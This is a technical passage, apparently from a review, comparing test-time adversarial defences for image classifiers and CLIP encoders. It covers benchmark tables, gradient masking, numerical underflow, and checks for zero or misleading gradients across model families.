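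$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = 0.03 + 0.042\,r(x)$$

Ten copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ have an average embedding $\bar f_\sigma(x)$. ReACT-CLIP moves the original embedding towards this average and then the same distance beyond it:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + 2\big(\bar f_\sigma(x) - f(x)\big)$$

If $r(x)$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.072, or about 18 of the 256 brightness levels. The method applies the correction only if $r(x)$ plus a second score reaches 0.7. The second score measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change after a mild random alteration to the image. All of this needs only embeddings, so it would work with an encoder that a defender can query but not differentiate.

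Malik and colleagues compared the methods on 12 datasets, using ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's smaller image encoders, and ten PGD steps:

| Defence | Input gradient? | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Anti-adversary layer | Yes | 61.93% | 14.15% | 0.67% | 0.08% |
| TTC | Yes | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 5.52% |
| DOC | Yes | 62.87% | 43.65% | 32.44% | 2.08% |
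| MAC | Yes | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 8.75% |
| Defend-CLIP | No | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | No | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.83% |

Defend-CLIP, Brahma and Biswas's method, also averages the embeddings of noisy copies, but with a fixed noise level. At perturbation limits of 1/255 and 4/255, both gradient-free defences scored higher than every defence that used an input gradient.

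However, the reported accuracies at the larger limits are too high. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 16/255 can also submit an image changed by only 1/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most 58.47%, and MAC's at 4/255 is at most 23.72%. Stronger attacks on undefended CLIP apparently produce images that are easier for these defences to recognise or repair.

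Malik and colleagues also calibrated the formula for $\sigma(x)$ on attacked images from Caltech256, which is one of the 12 test datasets.

### The September 2026 comparison

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, tested a wider range of defences on three CLIP image encoders. These are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. ViT-L/14 is the largest, and the number in each name gives the patch width in pixels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps and a limit of 1/255 for the attacks:

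| Defence | ViT-B/32, attacked | ViT-B/16, attacked | ViT-L/14, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| Hedge Defense | 3.5% | 4.1% | 10.1% | 66.4% |
| ET3 | 12.4% | 10.2% | 16.1% | 66.3% |
| Crops and flips | 24.1% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 71.5% |
| TTC | 24.6% | 27.8% | 35.8% | 54.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 10.8% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 68.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 17.4% | 30.5% | 43.2% | 64.2% |
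| R-TPT | 30.2% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 43.6% | 39.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |

The low-pass filter only removes fine detail from the image and uses no gradient. On the two encoders with smaller patches, it did better than TTC, ET3, Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer. R-TPT, which tunes the text prompt and combines many views, did better still but took 176 milliseconds per image. TTC took 34 milliseconds and undefended CLIP took 3.4.

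Wang and colleagues describe ET3, a defence by Mirza, D'Orazio, Melamed and Masi, as changing the image to minimise CLIP's "input energy". Researchers usually define a classifier's energy as $-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. Lowering this energy mainly raises the logits of the classes CLIP already considers likely. If ET3 uses the usual definition, it resembles the anti-adversary layer in reinforcing the current prediction.

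Wang and colleagues' own method, Backdoor as Probe, uses TTC's objective. It edits one layer of the image encoder so that the shift an attack typically causes in the layer's activations produces a measurable signal. When the signal passes a threshold, the defence moves the image two steps away from its own embedding and then one step towards activations typical of clean images. Over 16 datasets, accuracy under attack was 52.3% with the steps away and 22.3% without them. Moving an image away from its own embedding can therefore help considerably as part of a larger procedure, even though TTC alone averaged only 24.5% in the same tests.

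Some of these figures include an artefact. On a dataset of aircraft photographs with ViT-B/16, Backdoor as Probe scored 22.4% under attack but only 20.7% on clean images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Malik and colleagues call the likely cause label leakage. An attack that pushes an already misclassified image away from its true class reveals something about that class, so a defence that reverses the push may classify the image correctly. To avoid this, they attacked only images that undefended CLIP had classified correctly.

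TTC's measured accuracy under attack also depends on implementation. With ViT-B/32, the same attack limit and the same number of PGD steps, Xing and colleagues reported 38.41% for TTC on ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues measured 24.6%. Results under stronger attacks differ even more. Wang and colleagues ran one targeted component of AutoAttack at 4/255 against ViT-B/16, and TTC averaged 0.6% on the general object datasets. Malik and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same limit against ViT-B/32 on a different set of nine datasets, and TTC's accuracy was 23.56%.

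### Why the anti-adversary layer corrects labels here

The anti-adversary layer reinforces the label the model already predicts, and on CIFAR-10 it almost never changed that label. On ViT-L/14, however, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 37.1%, so it must have changed the predicted labels of at least 36.5% of the attacked images. Three differences from the original setting could explain why it changed so many more labels.

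Wang and colleagues state that they kept each baseline's original settings, which for this layer would mean two steps of 0.15. Steps that long may overshoot, carrying an attacked image right across a narrow region of the wrong class. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which would fit this explanation if clean images lie in much wider regions.

The objective may also differ. Xing and colleagues adapted the layer to CLIP by raising the image's similarity to the best-matching description instead of lowering the cross-entropy. This objective does not penalise similarity to the other classes. If an attacked photograph of a cat has similarity 0.30 to "dog" and 0.29 to "cat", a step that raises the first to 0.31 may raise the second to 0.32 and correct the label. With this objective, the label can change even with only two classes and a very short step.

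Finally, Xing and colleagues' version of the layer may start from a random point, since its clean accuracy varies between runs and the original layer involves no randomness. Noise alone cannot account for the corrections, because in their tests on attacked ImageNet images it gave 1.77% accuracy, while the layer gave 8.67%. Their version also lowered clean accuracy from 59.69% to 54.27%, so it changed the predicted labels of at least 5% of the clean images.

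The two teams' published work does not establish the cause. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the layer to CLIP, and the attack functions and options in Xing and colleagues' released code do not include it. A developer could find the cause by running the layer on cross-entropy, starting from the unaltered image, with progressively smaller steps. If the corrections disappear, overshooting caused them. Even if they remain, the layer offers little protection against stronger attacks. At a limit of 4/255, the AutoAttack component reduced its accuracy to 2.7% on the general object datasets.

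### An attacker who does not know about the defence

Nearly all of these results, including R-TPT's, come from attacks on CLIP without the test-time defence. Xing and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to the image afterwards. Malik and colleagues follow the same protocol and say that DOC, MAC and Defend-CLIP do too. They argue that this is realistic because CLIP's weights are public but a user's defence is private.

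This is a reasonable model of someone who prepares images against CLIP in general and spreads them widely. It is less convincing for an attacker with a particular target, who can try the published defences at their default settings. Such an attacker can also exploit TTC's rule for clean images with a perturbation that makes the embedding so sensitive to noise that $\tau$ rises above 0.2. TTC then adds only noise, which barely helps.

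Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about TTC may be able to defeat it. In their appendix, they describe an attack that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and differentiates through that step, but they report no results for this attack.

Wang and colleagues tested an informed attack, but only on their own method. The attack is designed to fool the edited encoder while keeping the warning signal low, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 from 39.6% to 27.2%. It does not account for the three repair steps, so an attack that did might reduce accuracy further.

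## What happens when the gradient is zero, misleading or unavailable

The anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense, CODIP and TTC all change an image by following a gradient of the model they protect. Each of them keeps only the signs of that gradient or rescales it to a fixed length. This helps when the gradient is very small, but not when something else is wrong with it:

| Condition of the gradient | Example | Result of taking signs or rescaling |
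|---|---|---|
| Tiny but correct | Confident network | A full-length step in the right direction |
| Exactly zero | Decision tree | No step, or a division by zero |
| Wrong in direction | Network whose loss has fine ripples | A full-length step in the wrong direction |
| Random from call to call | Network that switches off random neurons | A full-length step in a partly random direction |
| Not accessible | Commercial service that returns labels | Nothing to take the sign of |

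Researchers more often classify gradient masking by its cause. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes that come from a defence's design, and call the result obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients depend on random choices at test time. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as running a network repeatedly on its own output. Training can also give a network gradients that point the wrong way, but they treat this case separately. Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially.

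Gradient shattering can affect a test-time defence in different ways. If a preprocessing step rounds each pixel to a whole brightness level, its slope is zero between levels, so backpropagation through it returns zero even when the network behind it is smooth. Numerical instability also counts as shattering, but it may produce a gradient that points in the wrong direction instead of a zero. The effect matters more to a defender than the cause, because it determines what the defence will do.

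### Very small gradients and rounding errors

For the linear classifier with margin $2x_1 - x_2$, multiplying the logits by 50 leaves every label unchanged but raises the margin at $(0.3, 0.4)$ from 0.2 to 10. The gradient of the cross-entropy for class A shrinks from about $(-0.90, 0.45)$ to $(-0.0045, 0.0023)$, but its signs stay the same, so the anti-adversary layer takes the same steps.

This works only while the computer gets the signs right. With two classes, the formula that Croce and Hein give for the gradient becomes

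$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,A) = (p_A - 1)\,\nabla_x z_A + p_B\,\nabla_x z_B$$

The weights $p_A - 1$ and $p_B$ are equal and opposite in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic $p_A$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. Software that evaluates the formula directly then computes a weight of zero on $z_A$, while $p_B$ is still a small positive number.

Suppose the logits are $z_A = 100(3x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_B = 100(x_1 + 2x_2)$. The margin is $100(2x_1 - x_2)$, which is 20 at $(0.3, 0.4)$. The true gradient points along $(-2, 1)$, but the computed one points along $(1, 2)$. The anti-adversary layer's first step of 0.15 therefore lowers both features and cuts the margin from 20 to 5 instead of raising it.

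With a margin of 120, the probability of class B is

$$p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{120}} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-53}$$

The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so $p_B$ becomes zero as well, and so does the whole gradient. The linear classifier reaches this margin at $(0.3, 0.4)$ with a factor of 600 instead of 100. The classifier is still smooth, and its label still changes at $(0.2, 0.5)$.

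*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies rounding and underflow (the replacement of very small numbers by zero) as major reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that many images on which a gradient attack fails have a loss below $10^{-8}$. With two classes, a loss that small corresponds to a margin above 18, where the rounding error in the example already occurs.

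The simplest fix is to differentiate the logit difference $z_A - z_B$, which involves no exponentials. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic is not enough at a margin of 120. It preserves $p_B$, but $p_A$ still rounds to 1 at margins above about 37, so the computed gradient would again point in the wrong direction.

Yu and colleagues build on an earlier method that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and treats that gap as a constant when computing gradients. This reduces a margin of 120 to 1 and gives the runner-up class a probability $p_B$ of 0.27. Their refinement recalculates the best scaling factor before each attack step. They tested both methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. After 100 PGD steps, accuracy was 79.12% with the ordinary cross-entropy, 40.15% with the earlier method and 40.12% with the refinement. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%.

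Such severe failures seem rare among robust networks. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested at the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, the refinement lowered measured accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. A defender who starts from a well-known adversarially trained network will probably have a usable cross-entropy gradient on most images.

### What each defence does at exactly zero

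Suppose a classifier assigns class A when its single feature exceeds 0.5, and class B otherwise. The gradient is zero at 0.52, although lowering the feature by 0.03 to 0.49 changes the label. The gradient is also zero at 0.49, so it gives a defence no indication that the boundary is only 0.01 away. Each defence's behaviour in this case is derived from its published algorithm, not measured on a classifier of this kind.

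In the algorithm that Alfarra and colleagues give, the anti-adversary layer starts from the unaltered input and updates the perturbation using the sign of the gradient. When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the perturbation stays at zero through every step and the layer returns the base classifier's own output. It still labels 0.52 as A and 0.49 as B. The layer therefore leaves accuracy unchanged but adds computation.

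Hedge Defense also takes no gradient steps, but it keeps its random start, so it classifies the input plus noise. If the noise is uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, the defended model corrects the attacked input at 0.49 one time in three and mislabels the clean input at 0.52 one time in six. The noise also lets some attacks succeed that would fail against the base classifier. An attacker with a limit of 0.03 can lower an input at 0.54 only to 0.51, which the base classifier still labels correctly but the defended model mislabels one time in three.

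With a zero gradient, Hedge Defense would add only random noise, which Wu and colleagues also tested alone. On their TRADES network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.09% without a defence, 54.51% with noise and 61.28% with Hedge Defense. A zero gradient would therefore have reduced the defence's 8.2-point gain to 1.4 percentage points.

Hedge Defense's gradient steps had almost no effect on an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.20% with noise and 1.25% with Hedge Defense. Under Square Attack, it was 56.41% with noise and 56.37% with Hedge Defense. The steps may have reinforced labels that were already wrong. These figures do not show a zero-gradient failure, because the network has a gradient.

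CODIP can fail much more visibly. It starts each search with no change to the image, so the gradient of its distance penalty is zero. The algorithm then divides zero by the gradient's length, which is also zero. Blau and colleagues' pseudocode has no safeguard against this, so most numerical software would return "not a number", which would then spread to the image and the distance.

A programmer might add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a zero gradient, the image then never moves, every class has a distance of zero, and the rule for breaking ties decides the label. NumPy and PyTorch return the first of several equal minima. The first class in CIFAR-10 is "airplane", so the defended model would give every image that label and have 10% accuracy. The top-$k$ version is safer if it lists its candidates in order of probability, because the tie then goes to the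 base classifier's prediction.

If the encoder's output is constant around the image, TTC's starting noise does not move the embedding. The sensitivity measure $\tau$ is therefore zero, and TTC's rule for clean images allows the counterattack. The gradient steps change nothing, so the weighted average of the perturbations after zero, one and two steps is the original noise. If the noise instead moves the image into another constant region and $\tau$ reaches 0.2, TTC skips the steps and again returns the noise.

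A programmer should also check how the code differentiates the distance between embeddings, because when that distance is zero, differentiating the square root of a sum of squares may return "not a number" instead of a zero gradient.

The noise that remains gives little protection. In tests by Xing and colleagues on 16 datasets, noise alone raised CLIP's average accuracy under attacks of 1/255 by only 1.2 points, to 3.86%, and did not help against attacks of 4/255.

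A zero cross-entropy gradient does not always affect the other defences in the same way. In the smooth two-class example with a margin of 120, the loss for the predicted class has a computed gradient of zero, but the loss for the other class has a large one. Hedge Defense adds the two losses and can still take steps. CODIP can move towards the other class but not towards the predicted one. The table compares this case with a classifier that is constant around the input:

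| Defence | Classifier constant around the input | Smooth classifier with a margin of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Returns the base classifier's label | Returns the base classifier's label |
| Hedge Defense | Classifies the input plus noise | Takes steps that reinforce the predicted class |
| CODIP | Fails, or picks the class that wins the tie | Fails, or with a safeguard picks the predicted class |
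| TTC | Classifies the image plus noise | Works normally, because it differentiates the embedding and not the softmax |

A developer should therefore test the gradient of the exact objective that the defence uses.

### A differentiable network with a misleading gradient

A wrong gradient can do more damage than a missing one. If the signs of the linear classifier's gradient were reversed, the anti-adversary layer's two steps of 0.15 would lower the margin at $(0.3, 0.4)$ from 0.2 to −0.7, changing a correct label to a wrong one.

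A signed step is weaker when some of its signs are wrong. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, a step with a share $q$ of correct signs achieves $2q - 1$ of the intended change. The step therefore has a fifth of its intended effect when 60% of the signs are correct, and no effect when 50% are correct.

A network's gradients can be zero or misleading even if every part of the network is differentiable. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, which adds the original image back to its output. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients pass through a network.

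They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only this front end, using adversarial training with a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely altered the images, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same. The combined networks then withstood gradient attacks remarkably well, although other attacks broke them easily:

| Network with front end | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | PGD with estimated gradients | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
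|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84% | 80% | 59% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 23% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 62% | 21% | 0% |

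The tests used 500 images with an attack limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets, and 200 images with a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet. Boytsov and colleagues summarise accuracy under standard PGD as about 80–90%, but it ranged from 65% to 96% across the 14 networks they tested, 1 to 10 points below clean accuracy.

The last column shows that the front end gave little real protection. Because it barely changes an image, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient and differentiate the original classifier alone. This attack left none of the 14 networks above 3%.

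Boytsov and colleagues also looked for numerical faults in the gradients of one network design. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, both with and without the front end. The gradients with the front end included more extreme values, but counting zeros alone would not have revealed this.

PGD with estimated gradients calculates slopes by changing groups of pixels and comparing the resulting losses. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy to 5%, while PGD with the exact gradient left it at 88%. The exact gradient may have failed because it describes the slope of the loss only at a single point, which can differ greatly from the trend over the distance an attacker covers.

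The following one-feature margin shows how this can happen:

$$m(x) = x - 0.5 + 0.001\sin(5000x)$$

Suppose the margin is $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$. The sine term changes it by at most 0.001, so the margin rises with $x$ overall. But its slope is $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. The slope estimated from the margins at $x - 0.01$ and $x + 0.01$ is always between 0.9 and 1.1. The function is differentiable everywhere and its gradient is almost never zero, yet the gradient often points the wrong way. This is one possible mechanism, and the front end's gradients may mislead for another reason.

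The four test-time defences would have the same problem on these networks, because they would backpropagate through the front end and get the gradients that made PGD fail. This is an inference from the attack results, since Boytsov and colleagues did not add such a defence. A defender who knew the cause could take the gradient from the original classifier alone, as the attacker did.

This problem can also occur when the base classifier is adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues added the front end to a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The combined model's accuracy was 95.2% on clean images and 92.4% after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but it fell to 15.2% on adversarial examples generated using the network without the front end.

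Gradient masking can also occur without a front end. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues found that TRADES training masks gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight. Test-time defences often use TRADES networks as base classifiers, so each network needs its own check for masking.

### Gradients that vary and gradients out of reach

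Some models give a different gradient each time for the same image. Occasionally this happens by accident, when a developer forgets to take the network out of training mode and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, stays active. Boytsov and colleagues warn that such a network behaves much like a deliberately random one.

They also built models that randomly pick one of three networks for each prediction or gradient. When the three had the same architecture and ordinary training, PGD still reduced a ResNet-18 ensemble for CIFAR-10 to 2% accuracy, because the perturbations it found fooled all the members. When the three had different architectures and were all adversarially trained, the ensembles kept 64–67% accuracy under PGD, compared with an average of 30–52% for the members attacked individually. AutoAttack's setting for random models, which averages 20 gradient estimates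 at each step, combined with Square Attack, lowered these ensembles' accuracy to 29–47%.

A defender can use the same kind of averaging. Suppose the noise in one gradient entry is normally distributed, with a standard deviation twice the entry's true size. A single call then gives the right sign 69% of the time, and an average of 16 calls gives it 98% of the time. For a linear classifier with equal weights, averaging would raise the signed step from 38% to 95% of its intended effect. However, the defence would need 16 times as many gradient computations, or 4,800 per image for CODIP with ten classes.

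Randomness harms gradients estimated from outputs even more. PGD with estimated gradients left a single ordinary ResNet-18 at 3% accuracy, but a random ensemble of three at 66%. An estimate subtracts one loss from another, and in the ensemble the two losses may come from different networks. If two networks' losses on the same image differ by 0.1, and the estimate compares points 0.02 apart, the error in the slope is 5.

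A defender who can access a model only through an interface cannot compute its gradient, so none of the four defences can run as published. The defender may be able to estimate the gradient or use one from another model.

A defence should stop with an error when it cannot get a gradient. If the code instead catches the error and substitutes zeros, it will behave as in the traces above. The anti-adversary layer would appear to work while doing nothing, and CODIP might label every image "airplane".

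### Checks to run before adding a defence

Four measurements on a few hundred images can reveal most of these problems. They take far less computation than a full attack, and a developer can run them before building the defence.

A sensible first check is to compute the gradient several times for the same image. A deterministic model should give nearly the same result each time. If many of the gradient's signs change between runs, the developer should look for dropout or other randomness before continuing, because it also distorts the remaining checks.

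The developer can next measure the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, infinite or undefined. If many are zero, the developer can divide the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, and measure again. If the share of zeros drops sharply, they come from limited numerical precision and the developer can repair them. Rescaling would not remove the zeros in a decision tree.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automate a similar test for people who evaluate defences. Their software raises a warning if, for even one image in a small random sample, the whole gradient is zero or computing it causes an error. This test would miss a gradient that is zero in almost every entry, so the share of zero entries is more informative.

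To find a misleading gradient, the developer can compare it with changes in the objective $J$ over a short distance. For a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, a good gradient should satisfy

$$\frac{J(x+hv) - J(x-hv)}{2h} \approx v^\top \nabla_x J(x)$$

Each random vector requires two forward passes, while checking every entry of a CIFAR-10 gradient separately would take 6,144. The distance $h$ should match the size of the defence's steps. For the classifier with a threshold at 0.5 and an input of 0.52, $h = 0.01$ gives the points 0.51 and 0.53, which have the same label, so both sides of the comparison are zero and the gradient seems correct. With $h = 0.03$, the points are 0.49 and 0.55, and the comparison reveals the boundary.

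The most direct check is to take one of the defence's own steps and see whether the objective falls as much as the gradient predicts. For a signed step of size $\alpha$ that should lower $J$, the ratio of the actual to the predicted change is

$$r = \frac{J(x) - J\big(x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big)}{\alpha\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. If the objective is linear, $r$ is 1. A ratio near zero means that the step has little effect, and a negative ratio means that it makes the objective worse. For the rippled margin, with a step of 0.01 intended to raise the margin from a point where the slope is −4, $r$ is about −0.25. If the gradient is zero, the ratio is undefined.

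A good ratio means that the defence can lower its objective, but lowering it may not correct labels. For example, the linear classifier's margin has a ratio of exactly 1 everywhere, but the anti-adversary layer still leaves the attacked input at $(0.2, 0.5)$ in class B.

Pintor and colleagues also measure how much the loss varies very close to an image. They draw 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001, calculate the average change in loss as a share of the original loss, and raise a warning if it reaches 10%. This test can be unreliable for very confident classifiers, because the calculation divides by zero if the original loss has rounded to zero, and a harmless change can look large if the original loss is tiny.

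Attacks on the base classifier provide further evidence. Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.
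- An attack with no limit fails on some images.

Boytsov and colleagues' networks show two of these signs. Square Attack succeeded far more often than gradient attacks, and some CIFAR-10 networks with front ends kept part of their accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. Exact gradients normally help the attacker, as they did against three adversarially trained networks without front ends, with accuracy of 42–53% under ordinary PGD and 53–65% under PGD with estimated gradients. When attacks work better without exact gradients, that is a reason to distrust those gradients.

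Talluri describes an automated test based on how far the loss could still rise at the end of an attack. In its usual form, the test calculates

$$c = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x - x_0)^\top g$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $x$ the attacked one and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x$. If the loss were linear, $c$ would be the largest further increase that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows. A large value after many steps suggests that the attack kept moving without settling on a maximum. Talluri reports that the software's screening was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged. But a zero gradient makes $c$ zero as well, so the result is meaningful only if the share of zeros is low.

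All these measurements should cover both attacked and clean images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it can leave an image with a very large margin for the wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient for the pseudo-label may then be zero on the images that need repair, even if it looks normal on every clean image.

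## Matching the defence to the model family

The results of the checks above depend largely on the model's family. The table covers the main families. Its last column refers only to the papers that introduced the anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense, CODIP and TTC. Those papers report tests on neural image classifiers and CLIP, so a developer with another kind of model should look for a test on that kind, or run one.

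| Model family | Does an input gradient exist? | Is it informative? | Can the defender get it? | Tested in the original papers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network or vision transformer, ordinary training | Yes, almost everywhere | Locally accurate, but not perceptually aligned | Yes, with the weights | Yes; Hedge Defense and CODIP gain under 2 points |
| The same, adversarially trained | Yes, almost everywhere | Usually, unless masked | Yes, with the weights | Yes; larger gains, mostly against attacks that ignore the defence |
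| CLIP image encoder | Yes | Yes, for the embedding | Yes, the weights are public | Yes, TTC; against attacks that ignore it |
| Linear model | Yes, everywhere | Exact at any distance | Yes, from its weights | No |
| Support vector machine with a smooth kernel | Yes, everywhere | Near the stored examples | Yes, from a formula | No |
| Quantised or binarised network | Zero almost everywhere if it rounds activations | Only with a substitute slope | Often, from the full-precision original | No |
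| Spiking network | Zero almost everywhere | Only with a substitute slope | Yes, with the weights | No |
| Decision tree or boosted ensemble | Zero almost everywhere | No | Only for a smoothed or soft copy | No |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Zero for the label, nonzero for distances | Yes, for distances | Yes, with the stored examples | No |
| Text classifier | For word embeddings, not for words | As a ranking of word swaps | Yes, with the weights | No |
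| Model behind an interface | Depends on the hidden model | Depends on the hidden model | Only by estimate or from another model | No |

### Neural image classifiers and CLIP

For convolutional networks and vision transformers, training matters more than architecture. Anyone with an ordinarily trained network should consider replacing it with an adversarially trained one before adding a gradient-based test-time defence. Even with an adversarially trained network, a usable gradient is necessary but does not guarantee that the defence will work, as tests by Croce and colleagues showed.

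For CLIP's image encoders, the choice depends more on the expected attacker and on the gradient-free alternatives, several of which scored higher than TTC.

### Linear models, kernels and nearest neighbours

A linear model has the most reliable gradient, because the effect of a step of any length can be calculated from its weights. But in the linear example, neither the anti-adversary layer nor CODIP corrected the attacked input.

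A support vector machine classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, called support vectors. With the common radial kernel, its score is

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a support vector, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on its class, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The sign of $s$ decides the label. The gradient follows directly:

$$\nabla s(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(x-x_i)\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2}$$

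The gradient of an RBF-kernel SVM shrinks quickly with distance from the support vectors. If $\gamma$ is 10 and the nearest support vector is 4 units away, the exponential is at most about $3 \times 10^{-70}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Using 64-bit arithmetic, or dividing every exponential by the largest one, recovers the signs of the gradient. But the score separates only two classes, so a small step that raises the model's confidence keeps whatever label the attacker produced.

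A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest stored example. The label is piecewise constant, but the distances are smooth. If $a$ is the closest example of class A and $b$ the closest of class B, a natural margin for A is

$$m(x) = \|x-b\|_2^2 - \|x-a\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla m(x) = 2(a-b)$$

With $a = (0.45, 0.4)$ and $b = (0.05, 0.6)$, this margin equals $0.4\,(2x_1 - x_2)$, so the classifier has the same boundary as the linear example. The attacked input $(0.2, 0.5)$ is closer to $b$, and the anti-adversary layer would move it even closer.

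A developer can make a nearest-neighbour classifier differentiable by replacing the vote among neighbours with weights that decline smoothly with distance. Computing the gradient then requires a pass over the stored examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). If the classifier measures distances between neural-network features, the defender must also differentiate the network.

### Networks with hard steps

Quantisation stores a network's numbers at low precision to save memory and time. Rounding only the weights leaves the input gradient intact, because the weights are constants when the network classifies an image, but rounding the activations turns each layer into a step function with zero slope between steps. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with each activation rounded to 1 or −1. Spiking networks also contain a step, because each unit accumulates input and sends a pulse when the total crosses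 a threshold.

The usual remedy is a surrogate derivative. The forward pass runs the network unchanged, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function in place of each hard step's own. For rounding, the simplest choice is a slope of 1. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea, which they called backward pass differentiable approximation, to attack defences with non-differentiable parts.

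Suppose the linear classifier rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing $2x_1 - x_2$. The true gradient at $(0.3, 0.4)$ is zero, but the surrogate gives $(2, -1)$, which is the right direction. A signed step of 0.15 has roughly its intended effect. A step of 0.04 has none, because 0.34 rounds back to 0.3 and 0.36 back to 0.4. The defence's steps therefore have to be large enough, individually or in total, to cross the rounding thresholds.

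The backward pass adds little computation for a quantised network, but the software that runs such networks on phones and small devices often cannot run one. A developer who has the full-precision original can compute the gradient on that instead. For a spiking network, the defender must backpropagate through every time step. If the network encodes pixels as random pulses, the gradient also varies between runs and must be averaged over several of them.

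Errors from surrogate slopes accumulate over many layers. The ratio of actual to predicted change described above is a good way to detect this, provided the developer measures the actual change on the quantised or spiking network rather than on its smooth stand-in.

### Trees and boosted ensembles

A decision tree's only useful information is the position of its thresholds, which a gradient at a single point misses. Smoothing recovers some of it. For the classifier that assigns A when its feature exceeds 0.5, let $F(x)$ be the probability that the label is A after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

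$$F(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{\sigma}\right), \qquad F'(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.05$, $F(0.52)$ is 0.66 and the slope there is about 7.4, whereas the original classifier's slope at that point is zero.

The defender can estimate this slope from labels alone. For each noise value $\delta$ drawn, the defender records 1 if the noisy input gets label A and 0 otherwise, multiplies the result by $\delta/\sigma^2$, and then averages over all draws. At 0.52, an estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 12, which is larger than the slope, and averaging 100 draws reduces it to about 1.2.

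A soft decision tree avoids the sampling. It replaces each test with a sigmoid, so that an input goes partly down both branches:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-0.5)/T}}$$

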